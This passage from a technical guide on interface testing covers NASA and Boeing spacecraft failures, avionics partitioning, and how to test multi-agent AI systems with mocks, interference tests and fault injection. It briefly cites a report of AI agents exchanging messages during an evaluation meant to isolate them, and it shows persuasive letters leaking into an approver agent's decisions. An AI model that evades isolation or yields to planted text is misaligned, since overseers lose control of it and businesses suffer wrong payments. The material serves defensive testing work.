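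The navigators could not measure the size of the discrepancy well. They measured the orbiter's speed from the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows only motion towards or away from Earth, and most of each push was at right angles to the line of sight from Earth. If a push is at 85 degrees to that line, less than 9% of it appears in the Doppler data. The sideways part still shifted the orbiter's path closer to Mars.

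The orbiter regularly sent back to Earth its own calculations of the speed changes, in the right unit, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. NASA concluded that comparing these figures with the tracking data early on might have uncovered the error. The navigators had joined the project shortly before launch, after others had tested the ground software, and had not attended the main design reviews.

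They also handled the problem informally. JPL had a procedure for reporting anomalies that would have kept the discrepancy on record until somebody closed it, but NASA (2000) noted in a second report on the loss that nobody used it and the teams discussed the problem by email. At the time, a team lead and one navigator were looking after the orbiter in an office that was running three missions.

The teams also did not settle a disagreement among their calculations as the orbiter approached Mars. The navigators computed its path in three ways, and the method that used only Doppler data kept placing it closer to the planet than the others did. Shortly before arrival, staff discussed an extra manoeuvre to raise the path, but they had not prepared or tested one, and the sequence already running on the orbiter left no time for it.

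NASA found no evidence that anyone had tested the ground program end to end, from thruster data to predicted course. Developers had checked the program on its own, and others had checked the navigation algorithms, but neither check caught the wrong unit. The investigators treated it as the kind of mistake every project makes, and were more critical of the missing checks that should have caught it.

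### Mars Polar Lander, 1999

Ten weeks later NASA lost the lander as well. It stopped transmitting as planned on 3 December 1999, as it prepared to enter the atmosphere, and NASA never heard from it again. In JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), a review board traced the probable cause to an interface between the landing legs and the software that controlled the engines.

The lander had to shut down its engines within 50 milliseconds of touching the ground, or it might tip over. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor that signalled contact. The software read the sensors 100 times a second and accepted two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. To guard against an early signal, the software could not act on a touchdown until the radar measured a height of 40 metres.

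The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, and the movement made the sensors give brief false signals. Ground tests showed that most of these lasted long enough to count as two readings. According to JPL's reconstruction, the software would then have stored the false touchdown as "true" for the affected leg, and nothing in the program would have changed the value back when the sensor stopped signalling. At 40 metres the program would have checked for faulty sensors by looking for any that were still signalling. The false signals had ended long before, so it would have treated the sensors as healthy. It would then have found the stored "true" and shut down the engines, and the lander would have hit the ground at 22 metres per second instead of 2.4.

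Engineers on the next lander, planned for 2001, fixed the fault with one line of code, which resets the stored value at each reading.

The leg engineers knew about the false signals, and the software requirements included protection against premature ones. But the requirement did not describe what happens when the legs unfold, and the software's designers did not allow for it.

Before launch, Lockheed Martin unfolded the legs in a full-scale test that should have revealed the problem. According to Thomas Young, who led an independent review of NASA's Mars programme, a design error had left the touchdown sensors wrongly wired, so they produced no signals. Engineers corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test, Young said in remarks reported by Spaceflight Now. When engineers tested the similar 2001 lander in January 2000, the sensors tripped in four of five leg deployments.

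Engineers had also foreseen the failure. After the loss of the orbiter, JPL asked more than 50 senior engineers to list everything that could go wrong in the landing, and their list included a premature touchdown signal. Lockheed Martin satisfied them by describing how it had designed and tested the software, but running the software with the corrected hardware would have been a better answer.

No flight data confirm this explanation, because the project had saved money by building the lander without the means to transmit during its descent. The board called the evidence for an early shutdown compelling because the logic was faulty and repeated ground tests had triggered the fault. But it could not rule out six other plausible causes, including a steep slope at the landing site and propellant that shifted between the tanks and unbalanced the lander.

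### Starliner, 2019

Twenty years later Boeing had the same kind of problem with Starliner, a capsule it was developing to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. On 20 December 2019 an Atlas V rocket launched it on a test flight with nobody aboard. The rocket released Starliner just short of a stable orbit, and the capsule then had to fire its own engines at a set time to reach one.

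Starliner set its mission clock by reading the time from the rocket's computer. Its software took the reading before the rocket had set the value for the final countdown, so the clock was wrong by 11 hours. After separation, the capsule ran steps that belonged to another part of the flight. It used propellant on fine adjustments to its orientation and did not start the engine burn on time. Controllers had trouble reaching it by radio, and by the time they had put it into a safe orbit, it no longer had enough propellant to visit the station.

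The clock error prompted Boeing's engineers to re-examine other software while the capsule was still in orbit. The service module, which holds the main engines, separates from the capsule before re-entry. The engineers found that the software for discarding it had the wrong map of which valve fed which thruster. The module could have fired the wrong thrusters after separation and hit the capsule. Boeing sent up a correction hours before Starliner landed in New Mexico on 22 December.

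John Mulholland, Boeing's programme manager, described the testing to reporters in February 2020. A continuous run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours, so engineers had split the flight into phases and tested each one separately. Their joint test with the rocket's software stopped when the capsule separated. The clock was already wrong at that moment, but it only mattered in the minutes afterwards, and the test of the next phase started with a correct clock. For the disposal of the service module, they had used an emulator, a program that stands in for hardware, and it did not carry the real valve map. (How far to trust emulators is a subject for the later section on test rigs.)

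Because the engineers split the flight into phases and started each test afresh, they did not test how the capsule passed its clock setting from one phase to the next. Splitting the flight was still a reasonable way to run more tests in a busy laboratory, and it probably found many errors within the phases. In July 2020 a joint NASA and Boeing review recommended a full run before every flight, with as much flight hardware as possible. Starliner reached the station on its second uncrewed flight in May 2022.

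### The procedure

A test campaign that would have caught these errors begins by checking one part's output against its specification. The testers then connect pairs of real parts, and finally run the whole chain and check its results against a measurement the chain did not produce.

**Check conformance to the specification.** The tester gives the part an input whose correct output somebody has worked out by hand from the specification, not from the part's code. One firing of known force and length would have exposed the orbiter's error, because the number in the file would have been less than a quarter of the correct one. It helps if the team that will use the output judges it, and NASA's investigators recommended that the technical staff who used the lander's ground software sign it off. Conformance tests can only be as complete as the specification, though. A tester working from the lander's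 touchdown requirement could have fed in a single stuck sensor, seen the software ignore it, and passed the faulty program.

**Each program's real output should be tested with the program that receives it.** Developers often test a program with sample files they have written themselves, which contain whatever they expect to receive. The orbiter's navigators discovered the format errors when they first tried to use the real file, when the spacecraft was already on its way to Mars. A trial before launch would have found these errors earlier, but it might still have missed the wrong unit, because the navigation software accepted the numbers and produced a believable course. The tester has to know what the receiving program should do with the input, as well as whether it accepts it.

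The tester also has to check that the signal arrives. In the lander's leg test, disconnected sensors gave the same result as working sensors that sent no false signals. If somebody had triggered each sensor by hand before the test and checked for a response, they would have found the wiring error. After a correction, the tester has to rerun the test, and the later section on changes covers how much else to repeat.

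**Tests should run the full chain for its full duration.** The lander's radio software had an error that only a long test would have shown. The lander was supposed to switch to a backup receiver if 24 hours passed without a command from Earth. But after landing, the timer restarted whenever the lander woke from sleep, and the lander never stayed awake for 24 hours. A separate logic error stopped the countdown from starting until a command had arrived after landing, which a lander with a broken receiver could not get. JPL found that engineers had run several tests past the moment of landing, but each time they sent commands straight afterwards, as they would if the landing had gone well. These errors probably did not cause the loss, because a sequence due a few days later would usually have switched receivers anyway.

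Engineers can shorten a long test by speeding up a simulated clock, which works well for most purposes. But if the test software supplies the time, the test doesn't cover how the system obtains the time or when it resets a timer. Starliner's clock had the first kind of fault and the lander's radio had the second. At least one run therefore needs to use the system's own clock.

**Testers should compare the result with an independent measurement**, one that reaches them by a different route from the value it checks. Two were available for the orbiter, its own calculations of each push and the path computed from Doppler data alone. NASA also criticised the mission for depending on one tracking method when others were in development, such as tracking the orbiter together with a spacecraft already circling Mars. For months, the navigators' independent figures differed from the main estimate, but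 the difference changed nothing. A test plan should therefore state in advance how large a difference stops the work and who has the authority to stop it.

Few projects have the resources for all of this testing. JPL's two Deep Space 2 probes, which travelled with the lander and were meant to bury themselves in the ground, are an example. The project had planned to test a complete, powered probe by firing it into the ground, but managers cancelled the test because of the schedule and because they wanted the test unit for something else. Both probes disappeared, and JPL could not determine which of four plausible causes was responsible.

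JPL drew the rule "test as you fly, and fly as you test" from these losses. JPL allowed exceptions but wanted each one assessed, compensated for and reported to senior managers. A team can do this by listing every part it replaced, every phase it shortened and every connection it tested only in sections. The lander's list would have included its radio link to Mars Global Surveyor, which engineers tested piece by piece with a test set and never as a whole. Starliner's list would have included the clock handover and the service module.

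### Dollars and cents in the invoice system

Suppose the company with the invoice system opens an American office. A paper merchant there sends an invoice for $8,000. The reader agent writes the amount in dollars, as 8000. The bank's payment tool takes amounts in cents, so when the payment agent passes on 8000, the bank sends $80.

The schema requires a number and receives one. The approver agent compares 8000 with a budget in dollars and correctly approves it. The reader and payment agents both get full marks in component tests, because 8000 is the figure on the invoice and the payment agent transfers exactly the number in the record. This is the same kind of error as the orbiter's, with a factor of 100 instead of 4.45. The orbiter's specification was ignored, but here the unit was never specified. The company first has to specify it, and chooses cents. The four tests then give these results.

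| Test | What the tester does | Correct result | Result with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance | Gives the reader agent an invoice for $8,000 | The record contains 800000 | The record contains 8000 |
| Real output to real consumer | Passes that record to the payment agent, connected to a test account at the bank | A transfer of $8,000 | A transfer of $80 |
| Full chain, full duration | Lets an invoice run for its 30-day term, with a merchant who sends reminders for unpaid sums | One payment and no reminder | $80, then a reminder for $7,920, then a payment of $79.20 |
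| Independent measurement | Compares the bank statement with the original invoice | The sums agree | They differ by a factor of 100 |

The comparison in the last row has to use the bank statement and the original document. The reader agent's records and the payment agent's log both show 8000, but the log took its number from the records, so comparing them can't reveal a mistake in the unit.

The choice of test amounts also matters. A range limit would not catch this error, because $80 is an ordinary invoice. If the schema required a whole number, an invoice for $8,412.37 would expose the error, since the reader agent would write 8412.37 and the software would reject it. Whole-dollar amounts would still be accepted. Test invoices should therefore include amounts with and without cents, and some should be in other currencies.

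Language models complicate the conformance test because their mistakes can be inconsistent. The orbiter's ground program made the same mistake with every firing, so a single example would have revealed it. A reader agent may write 8000 for one invoice and 800000 for another, depending on whether the merchant printed "$8,000" or "$8,000.00", or for no visible reason. The payment agent may also convert the sum itself when a description field contains the words "eight thousand dollars", so the chain works for those invoices. If an engineer repairs the fault by multiplying every amount by 100, the invoices that were already right become $800,000 payments. Testers need to run many documents in different layouts, and to run the same document more than once.

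The whole chain needs repeated runs for the same reason. If an agent system gets the amount wrong in 2% of runs, ten runs will all succeed about 82% of the time (0.98 to the tenth power). One successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence of a low error rate.

### Traces and mocked models

Running the real agents hundreds of times is slow and expensive, so developers use trace-based tests for a quick check after each change to their code. These tests apply rules to the trace of a run, which records each message to a model, each response, each tool call with its arguments, and what the tool returned. For the invoice system, such a test might require that the payment tool runs exactly once per debt, that an approval comes before the payment in the log, and that the amount in the tool call is 800000.

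The rules should allow harmless variation. An agent may look up the supplier's account before checking the budget on one run and after it on the next, and both orders are fine. A test that requires one exact sequence of steps will fail on such differences, and developers will soon ignore it. But if the test checks only the final payment, it will pass a run in which the payment agent skipped the approval and happened to pay a valid invoice. A few rules about order, count and amount avoid both problems.

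Developers make such tests fast and repeatable by replacing the model with a mock, a piece of software that returns a stored response. When the payment agent would consult its model, for example, the mock returns a fixed instruction to pay record 114. The rest of the software is real, and it reads the instruction, checks it against the schema, applies the permission rules, calls a test version of the payment tool and writes the trace. The test finishes in seconds and can run on every change.

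Mocks work well for testing the ordinary code around the agents. A developer can store a response in which the model tries to pay an unapproved record, and confirm that the permission rules block the payment. A live model might take a very long time to attempt this. Mocks can also show whether a retry after a lost connection sends a second payment, since that depends on the code rather than the model's judgement.

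A mock returns a stored answer whatever message it receives, so it can't show what the live model would do. If a programmer accidentally removes the currency from the message to the payment agent, a live model might guess the wrong currency, but the mock still returns its stored answer. If a supplier updates the model behind its agent, the mock continues to return the old model's response, and the tests still pass.

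Mocks also tend to hide interface errors. For example, the payment agent's supplier might have to test without the reader agent. It writes a mock reader agent that returns 800000 for an $8,000 invoice, because its tool counts in cents. The reader agent's supplier writes a mock payment agent that accepts 8000. Both suppliers' tests pass because each has tested its product against its own assumption about the other. Similarly, Starliner's engineers checked the disposal software against an emulator that lacked the real valve map.

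Recording a mock's records is safer than writing them by hand. If the company runs the real reader agent on 200 real invoices and stores the records, the payment agent's supplier can use those as its mock. Anyone who compared the transfers in the first test with the invoices would then see that they were a hundredth of the right sum. The recordings go out of date whenever a supplier changes its agent, so the company has to renew them and periodically check that the live agent still produces similar records.

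Even a trace from a fully live run is limited evidence of the final effect, because it contains only what the software around the agents recorded. In the dollar case, it accurately records a call with the amount 8000 and the bank's reply that the payment succeeded. To check the last step, the company can add itself to its list of suppliers, send the system an invoice for $84, and look at the bank statement. If the unit is wrong, the statement will show 84 cents.

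## Keeping parts that share resources from disturbing each other

The tests in the previous section follow what one part sends to another. Parts can also affect each other without sending anything, because they use the same computer, memory or budget, and a diagram of the messages between them does not show these effects. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999), a report for the FAA and NASA, gives the Soviet probe Phobos 1 as an example. According to the report, a buffer for keyboard input overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function, and the mission was lost as a result.

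### Why aircraft functions came to share computers

Aircraft builders traditionally gave each function, such as the autopilot, flight management or the displays, its own computers. Engineers call this a federated architecture. It contains faults well because the functions share almost nothing except the data they exchange, which the receiving function can check and reject.

Giving each function its own computers is also expensive. Builders install several copies of each computer in case one fails, typically at least four for the primary flight controls, three for the autopilot and two for flight management. Rushby counted as many as 50 processors among the major functions of a large airliner. Even so, a spare computer in one function could not take over for another, so a single faulty processor could be enough to keep the aircraft on the ground.

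Separate computers also led to poor control. The autothrottle set engine thrust and the autopilot set pitch without coordination, so each kept disturbing the speed or flight path that the other was controlling, most noticeably in turbulence.

Integrated modular avionics (IMA) runs several functions on one shared computer, with internal redundancy to cover hardware failures. *Real-Time Operating Systems and Component Integration Considerations in Integrated Modular Avionics* (Krodel and Romanski, 2007), a study for the FAA, cites the Boeing 777's information management system, built by Honeywell, as a successful example. IMA use had expanded rapidly over the previous two decades, according to *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018), guidance from the European aviation regulator, EASA.

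On a shared computer, a faulty function can take all the processor's time, overwrite another function's memory or send commands to that function's actuators. The affected function can do almost nothing about it, because the fault disrupts the machine it runs on. The computer therefore has to provide partitions, which are protected shares of its resources, so that one function cannot disturb another.

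Regulators require testing of flight software in proportion to the harm a function could do, so their requirements alone don't rule such faults out. Software whose malfunction could contribute to a catastrophe has to meet Level A, the strictest level, and less critical software meets lower ones. If a lightly tested function can break the autopilot on the same computer, either every function on that computer has to meet Level A or something has to keep them apart.

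Rushby adds that a fault in one function can harm another while the first keeps working. A function whose buffer briefly overflows into another function's memory may still do its own job and pass its component tests. Showing that software has no unintended effects is also much harder than showing that it does its job.

### What partitioning promises

Rushby proposed a "Gold Standard" for partitioning. A partitioned system should confine faults as well as an ideal system in which every partition has its own processor and devices, and all communication between partitions runs over dedicated lines.

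Nobody can run a test on an ideal system, so he gave a second version of the standard, which he credits to engineers at Collins, an avionics maker. The behaviour and speed of the software in one partition must not depend on the software in the others. Engineers can test this by running a function with the other partitions empty, then with them occupied, and checking that its results and speed stay the same. If the standard holds, each supplier can also develop and certify its software alone on the real computer, with simple stand-ins for the data it exchanges.

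The second version needs a qualification because functions do exchange data. An autopilot should change its behaviour when flight management sends it a new course. Partitioning therefore blocks only effects that arrive by unintended routes, and it lets through a wrong value in a legitimate message. Fault injection tests the effects of such errors.

EASA defines robust partitioning by the same comparison with a federated system and requires the isolation to hold in all circumstances, including hardware failures and design errors.

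### How ARINC 653 separates functions

ARINC 653, first published in 1997, is an industry standard for the interface between flight applications and their operating system. Its main mechanisms are memory protection, a fixed time schedule, controlled channels and health monitoring.

Memory protection usually relies on a hardware unit that checks every memory address a program uses against a table for that program's partition. Only the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, can change the tables. When the kernel switches partitions, it saves the contents of the processor's registers and loads those saved for the next partition, so each program resumes where it left off.

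Devices need the same protection. Some can write to memory without going through the protection unit, so a faulty program could tell such a device to write into another partition. Engineers can prevent this by cutting or hard-wiring some of the device's address lines. The Clementine spacecraft lacked a check of this kind on its data bus. A software fault sent garbage over the bus, and an attached device interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit.

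**The time schedule** is a list of partitions, each with a fixed slot, that the kernel repeats indefinitely. Xen Project's *What is the ARINC653 Scheduler?* calls the whole cycle the major frame and each slot a minor frame. Suppose a 100 ms major frame gives 40 ms to the autopilot, 30 ms to flight management and 20 ms to a maintenance log, leaving 10 ms spare. Then a bug sends flight management into an endless loop.

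| Time in each frame | Partition | What happens during the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0–40 ms | Autopilot | Runs as usual |
| 40–70 ms | Flight management | Loops until the kernel's timer stops it at 70 ms |
| 70–90 ms | Maintenance log | Runs as usual |
| 90–100 ms | None | Stays spare |

In the next frame, the failed flight management software wastes another 30 ms, but the autopilot still gets its 40 ms. Without the timer, flight management would have taken the processor at the 40 ms mark and never released it.

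The kernel has to control the timer. The Magellan spacecraft had a watchdog timer to interrupt a runaway program, but a program got stuck in a loop that did nothing except reset the watchdog. Magellan recovered only when other components reset the system.

To show that the partitions work, engineers have to measure the autopilot and the maintenance log, first with the flight management partition empty and then during the loop. They would check whether each slot still starts on time, whether the outputs are the same, and how long each task takes at its slowest, since averages can hide a problem. If the autopilot's longest task takes 38 ms of its 40 ms slot, a slowdown of just over 5% makes it overrun.

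An empty loop is a mild test. A loop that writes across all its own memory can push the autopilot's data out of the processor's cache, the small fast memory that holds recently used data, so the autopilot has to fetch that data again during its own slot. A loop that constantly calls the kernel may be mid-call when the timer fires, which can delay the switch.

Engineers also have to check shared devices. When the timer takes the processor away from flight management, that partition may still hold a lock on a disk that the maintenance log needs. The kernel could break the lock, but that might leave a half-finished update on the disk. Rushby concludes that partitions should not share such devices directly. A separate partition should own the device and serve the others, so that one client's failure cannot affect the service to another.

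The fixed schedule delays responses even when nothing fails. If a pilot presses a button just after the autopilot's slot ends, the autopilot cannot respond for 60 ms. Shorter frames would cut the wait but spend more processor time on switching. The usual alternative, letting the most urgent task interrupt the others, is more flexible, but it makes it harder to show that every task will always meet its deadline. A known flaw in this kind of scheduler caused the communications breakdowns of NASA's Mars Pathfinder in 1997. Its operating system included a remedy, but nobody had switched it on.

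**Controlled channels** carry the data that partitions are meant to exchange. A partition writes to a named port, and the company that assembles the system uses a configuration table to set which ports connect. A sampling port keeps only the latest message, which suits an altitude reading, while a queuing port keeps every message in order. Rushby also wants a separate buffer for each pair of partitions, since two senders sharing a buffer could overwrite each other's data.

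**Health monitoring** detects faults and applies the response that the configuration table sets for each. Krodel and Romanski list responses including ignoring the fault, restarting one process or the whole partition, and resetting the entire system. For the endless loop, a sensible response would be to restart flight management at its next slot. Engineers then have to repeat the measurements during the restart, because restarting also uses the processor, memory and devices.

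These mechanisms don't guarantee isolation. *Robust Resource Partitioning Approach for ARINC 653 RTOS* (2023) points out that the standard does not specify how to verify that partitions cannot reach each other's memory. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools and so has a commercial interest in the claim, quotes a warning that compliance with ARINC 653 does not assure robust partitioning.

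### Interference between processor cores

The schedule above assumes that one program runs at a time. A multicore processor can run the autopilot and the maintenance log at the same time on different cores, but they usually still share a cache and the connection to main memory. If the log pushes the autopilot's data out of the cache, or fills the connection with its own requests, the autopilot has to wait.

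Suppose 12 of the 38 ms in the autopilot's longest task are waits for main memory. If a program on another core doubles every wait, the task takes 50 ms and overruns its 40 ms slot. This can happen even if the other program has no fault and the kernel enforces every slot correctly. According to the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), such contention can make software take much longer than it does when running alone. Rushby noted in 1999 that even on single processors, the worst-case time was often twice the average because of the techniques used to speed up memory hardware.

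The FAA uses the term "interference channel" for a property of the computer that can cause this. Such a channel can exist even between programs that exchange no data. Test engineers look for these channels by running an application alone and then alongside programs written to overload one shared resource, such as the cache. The application's time slot must be long enough for the slowest run under overload.

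The FAA's guidance is not binding, but it sets out one way to satisfy the regulations. It asks a manufacturer to:

- document the processor, its active cores and its settings;
- identify the interference channels and verify whatever it uses to limit them;
- show that the software's combined demand never exceeds the available resources, with all of it running on the real processor.

The FAA considers simulation less likely to reveal errors, because the programs interact through proprietary mechanisms inside the chip. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) has the same status in Europe. Green Hills Software, which sells operating systems for aircraft, describes the FAA and EASA documents as substantially identical in its *AC 20-193 Overview*.

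Manufacturers have a strong incentive to achieve robust partitioning on a multicore processor, because once they have verified it, the guidance lets them test and time each application separately. Otherwise they generally have to test and time the applications with all the software running together. Part of the FAA's definition is that every partition must stay within its allotted time whether the other cores are idle or all busy.

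DO-297, a 2005 guidance document that both regulators accept with their own additions, divides the same work among companies. It lets a manufacturer collect evidence in stages, first for the shared computer, then for one application on it, then for several together. At each stage the suppliers record what they need from one another, such as a maximum running time or an amount of memory. EASA gives credit for the earlier stages but still lists as a concern that separately verified applications may not behave as intended when they share a computer. *Incremental Assurance of Multicore Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)* also notes that DO-297 was written before multicore processors reached aircraft.

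### What agents share

Suppose the company's reader, approver and payment agents exchange only records, but run on one platform and share one account with a model provider.

| Shared resource | How one agent can disturb another | Possible barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Context, the text a model receives at each step | The platform keeps one running conversation, so a merchant's plea for quick payment reaches the approver | A separate context for each agent, containing only the record |
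| Memory store, the notes agents save between jobs | The reader notes that a merchant "always bills in euros", and the payment agent retrieves this for a dollar invoice | Separate stores, or write access for one agent only |
| Files | The reader saves an old copy of the supplier list over a corrected one | One owner for each file |
| Credentials | The reader uses the payment agent's bank login and can therefore make payments | A login for each agent, with only the rights it needs |
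| Rate limits, the provider's cap on calls per minute | A large batch of documents uses up the cap, and a payment misses its due date | A fixed share for each agent |
| The model itself | All three agents misread the same badly scanned invoice | Different models |

Some of these barriers work much as they do on aircraft. Suppose the provider allows 600 calls a minute, and 500 documents arrive that each need three calls from the reader. Those 1,500 calls would use the whole cap for two and a half minutes, and the provider would refuse the payment agent's calls. If the company gives the reader 240 calls a minute, the approver 180 and the payment agent 120, with 60 spare, the reader needs a little over six minutes, but the payment agent no longer has to wait for it.

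A model's context has no equivalent of memory protection, because anything in it can influence the output, even text under a heading such as "for the approver only". Telling a model to ignore another agent's notes may often work, but it depends on the model complying, whereas an aircraft's protection unit works whatever the program does. The company can enforce separation only by controlling what the software puts into each context.

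The platform must also have no routes between its parts that its designers overlooked. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents had exchanged messages during a July evaluation meant to keep them isolated from one another.

Agent platforms also tend to be less fixed than aircraft computers. The FAA's multicore guidance is written for software that stays on the cores it starts on, and does not cover systems that move it around freely. Coding assistants, the main kind of connected agents that Reid and colleagues found in use, start workers while a job is running. Those workers may edit files in the same folder at the same time, and their number can vary from job to job.

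### The interference test

Rushby's testable standard carries over to agents with one change. The tester keeps one agent's inputs fixed, varies what another agent does, and checks whether the first agent's behaviour changes. Aircraft software should give identical outputs each time. A language model's outputs vary anyway, so the tester has to compare distributions:

*P*(*Y* | *x*, *r*) = *P*(*Y* | *x*, *r*′)

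Here *Y* is the output of the agent under test, *x* is its fixed input, and *r* and *r*′ are two different workloads for the other agent. The equation should hold for every pair of workloads.

The approver agent should refuse a record for €9,000 when the remaining budget is €8,500. The tester sends it this record 100 times while the reader agent is idle, 100 times while the reader processes ordinary invoices, and 100 times while the reader processes letters claiming that a director has already agreed to pay. The tester blocks the reader's handoffs, so none of these documents should affect the approver.

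Suppose the approver refuses 98 times with the reader idle, 97 times during the ordinary invoices and 84 times during the letters. The difference between 98 and 97 means nothing, since a second run of the idle condition could easily differ by as much. The standard error of the difference between 98% and 84% is

√(0.98 × 0.02 / 100 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 100) ≈ 0.039,

so the gap of 0.14 is about 3.6 standard errors wide, and chance is an unlikely explanation. The letters are reaching the approver somehow.

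Smaller effects take many more runs to detect. If the letters raise the approver's error rate only from 2% to 4%, the tester needs about 1,140 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. In a system that handles 1,000 invoices a month, that increase could mean 20 more wrong approvals a month, so the extra runs may be worthwhile.

To keep the comparison fair, the tester should run the three conditions in random order, because the provider's service may change during the day. Each run should start from the same copy of the memory store, since an agent that keeps notes changes even when nobody updates it. The tester should also log response times, failed calls and tool use, because an agent can reach the right decision too late.

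If the test finds an effect, the tester can find out which shared resource carries it by separating the resources one at a time and repeating the test. If the approver returns to 98 refusals once it has its own memory store, the letters were reaching it through the shared one.

### Contamination that stays behind

Memory stores need one more test because their effects can outlast the cause. When the kernel restarts a looping partition, the disturbance ends, but if the reader agent saves a note that "the director approves this merchant's invoices", the note remains after the letters are gone. The tester can stop the reader agent, leave the store unchanged, and run the approver again. If refusals stay near 84, the cause is something the reader left behind. If they return to 98, the cause was active only while the reader was working, as a shared rate limit would be.

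Deleting the note may not be enough. The approver may have used it in a decision and saved a note of its own, such as "approved as before". To undo the contamination, a company therefore needs to know which notes each agent read before writing a new one. It can then remove everything that depends on the false note, or restore a copy of the store from before the letters arrived.

The interference test covers only the workloads the tester tries, just as overload programs on a multicore processor reveal only the channels someone thought to overload. Removing a route altogether, where the company can, gives better evidence. If the approver's login has no right to read the reader's store, the tester can confirm this by attempting the read, and doesn't need to guess which notes might influence a model.

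Interference tests won't reveal the weakness in the last row of the table, because agents can make the same mistake without disturbing each other. The company still needs the earlier test that gives the agents the same documents. EASA also treats the two problems separately, listing both faults common to several identical modules and faults that spread.

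## Injecting faults where parts meet

Partitions let through a wrong value in a legitimate message, so testers use fault injection to find out what the receiver does with it. They deliberately introduce an error at a chosen point and observe how the system responds. Waiting for the error to happen by itself could take years, and an error in a real payment or brake command could cause harm.

### The procedure

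The tester starts with a fault model, a description of the errors to introduce. For messages, these might be loss, delay, duplication and changed content. For a computer in space, they might be errors caused by radiation, which a JPL tool imitates by changing the contents of chosen processor registers (NASA Tech Briefs, 2002).

The tester then chooses where to inject the error. In the invoice system, it could enter between the document and the reader agent, at either handoff, or between the payment agent and the bank's tool. The location can affect whether anybody notices. If a record loses its account number on the way to the approver agent, the approver may not react, because it only needs the amount. If the number is lost on the way to the bank's tool, the schema rejects the call.

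The trigger determines when the fault occurs. Suppose the payment agent orders a transfer and gets no reply. If the tester suppressed the order, the agent should send it again. If the tester let the order through and suppressed the bank's reply, sending it again pays the merchant twice, unless the bank recognises a repeated order. The agent gets no reply in either case, so a campaign that only suppresses orders would make resending look like good recovery and miss the risk of paying twice.

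A small program between sender and receiver usually injects the fault. The tester also runs each task through this program with injection switched off, so that any difference between the runs comes from the fault and not from the program.

The tester then has to compare what the sender produced with what the receiver got, to confirm that the fault arrived. A run may end before the chosen message, or an agent may never call the broken tool. Such a run provides no evidence about tolerance, just as the Mars lander's disconnected leg sensors provided none about false signals. The agents should not see the labels that mark a fault. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) also removes these labels from the records of its 275 runs before anyone tries to diagnose a fault, since engineers investigating a real failure would not have them.

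Finally, the tester classifies each outcome. The system tolerated the fault if the final effect was still correct. It detected the fault if it stopped, refused or raised an alarm in time to prevent the harm. The failure was silent if the effect was wrong and nothing gave a warning. For example, if a fault changes €8,000 to €800 and the payment agent sends €800, the failure is silent even if a clerk finds it in the accounts a month later.

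A system can't work around every fault. If a document is permanently lost, the best the system can do is detect the loss, and a test that checks only whether the merchant was paid would mark a correct refusal as a failure.

### Operating systems, cars and aircraft

In the 1990s Philip Koopman and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built Ballista, which tested the interface between programs and operating systems by calling functions with exceptional arguments. The researchers kept a list of test values for each type of data. The list for a file might include an open file, a closed one and a number that had never referred to a file. The list for a length might include zero, a negative number and the largest number the computer could store. Ballista called each function with combinations of these values, or with a sample of them when there were too many.

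The lists belonged to the data types, so nobody had to write tests for individual functions. For example, a function that writes to a file takes a file, a memory address and a length. With ten values for each, the combinations give 1,000 tests.

The researchers sorted failures by severity. The worst crashed the whole machine, the next worst left the call hanging, and others killed the program that made the call. In a silent failure, the operating system accepted an impossible request and reported no error. The mildest failures returned a misleading error message.

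In 2000, Koopman and DeVale published test results for 15 operating system versions, covering up to 233 functions on each. Depending on the version, the systems handled 55% to 76% of the tests robustly and gave no sign of an error in roughly 6% to 19% of tests. On some versions, a single call from an ordinary program could crash the machine.

The silent failures took the most work to count. A test program can detect a crash or a hang, but it can't recognise a false report of success without knowing the right answer. When one version reported an error and another reported success for the same call, the researchers suspected a silent failure in the second. This method misses any bad value that every version accepts.

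ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, grades hazards from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D. It recommends fault-injection tests during software integration at levels A and B and highly recommends them at C and D. The tests mainly check safety mechanisms. For the car that brakes by itself, an engineer might cut the radar's messages and measure how long the controller takes to notice and reach a safe state. It has to do both before the fault could lead to a hazard.

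DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, requires robustness tests. Testers supply invalid values, corrupt data from other systems, start the software in abnormal conditions, make it overrun its time frame, and attempt state changes that the design forbids. They derive these tests from requirements, so somebody first has to write down what the software should do with bad input. Ballista needed only the general rule that an operating system should survive a bad call and report it. Tests derived from requirements can check for a specific correct response, but they miss whatever the requirements leave out, as happened with the Mars lander's touchdown requirement.

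### What 200 injected faults can show

Suppose a tester injects 200 faults into the records that reach the payment agent and confirms that all 200 arrived. The system detects 158 of them, or 79%. Another 200 would give a slightly different number. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for the underlying rate,

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is 0.79, *n* is 200 and *z* is 1.96. The result is 0.785 ± 0.056, so the data are compatible with a detection rate anywhere between about 73% and 84%.

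The formula assumes independent runs. If the tester injects 20 faults into each of only ten invoices, runs on the same invoice will tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the 200 runs carry about as much information as 200/(1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 30 independent runs, and the interval widens to about 62% to 90%. Adding new invoices narrows the interval more than repeating runs on the same ones.

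A single rate can also hide a weak spot. Perhaps 100 of the faults were lost records, all of which the system detected, and the other 100 were records with a missing field, of which it detected 58. The 79% then depends on the tester's decision to use equal numbers. In service, missing fields might be ten times as common as lost records, and the detection rate would be about 62%. ISO 26262 deals with this for hardware by weighting each type of failure by how often it occurs. For agents, such frequencies are mostly unknown, so it is safer to report each type of fault separately. (How many runs without any failure justify a pass belongs to the later section on acceptance.)

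### Lost and incomplete messages between agents

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment so far on faults between agents. It covers more than 29,000 runs of 100 tasks, including shopping and administration on websites, software repairs and office work. The researchers built every system in three arrangements and with three open-weight models.

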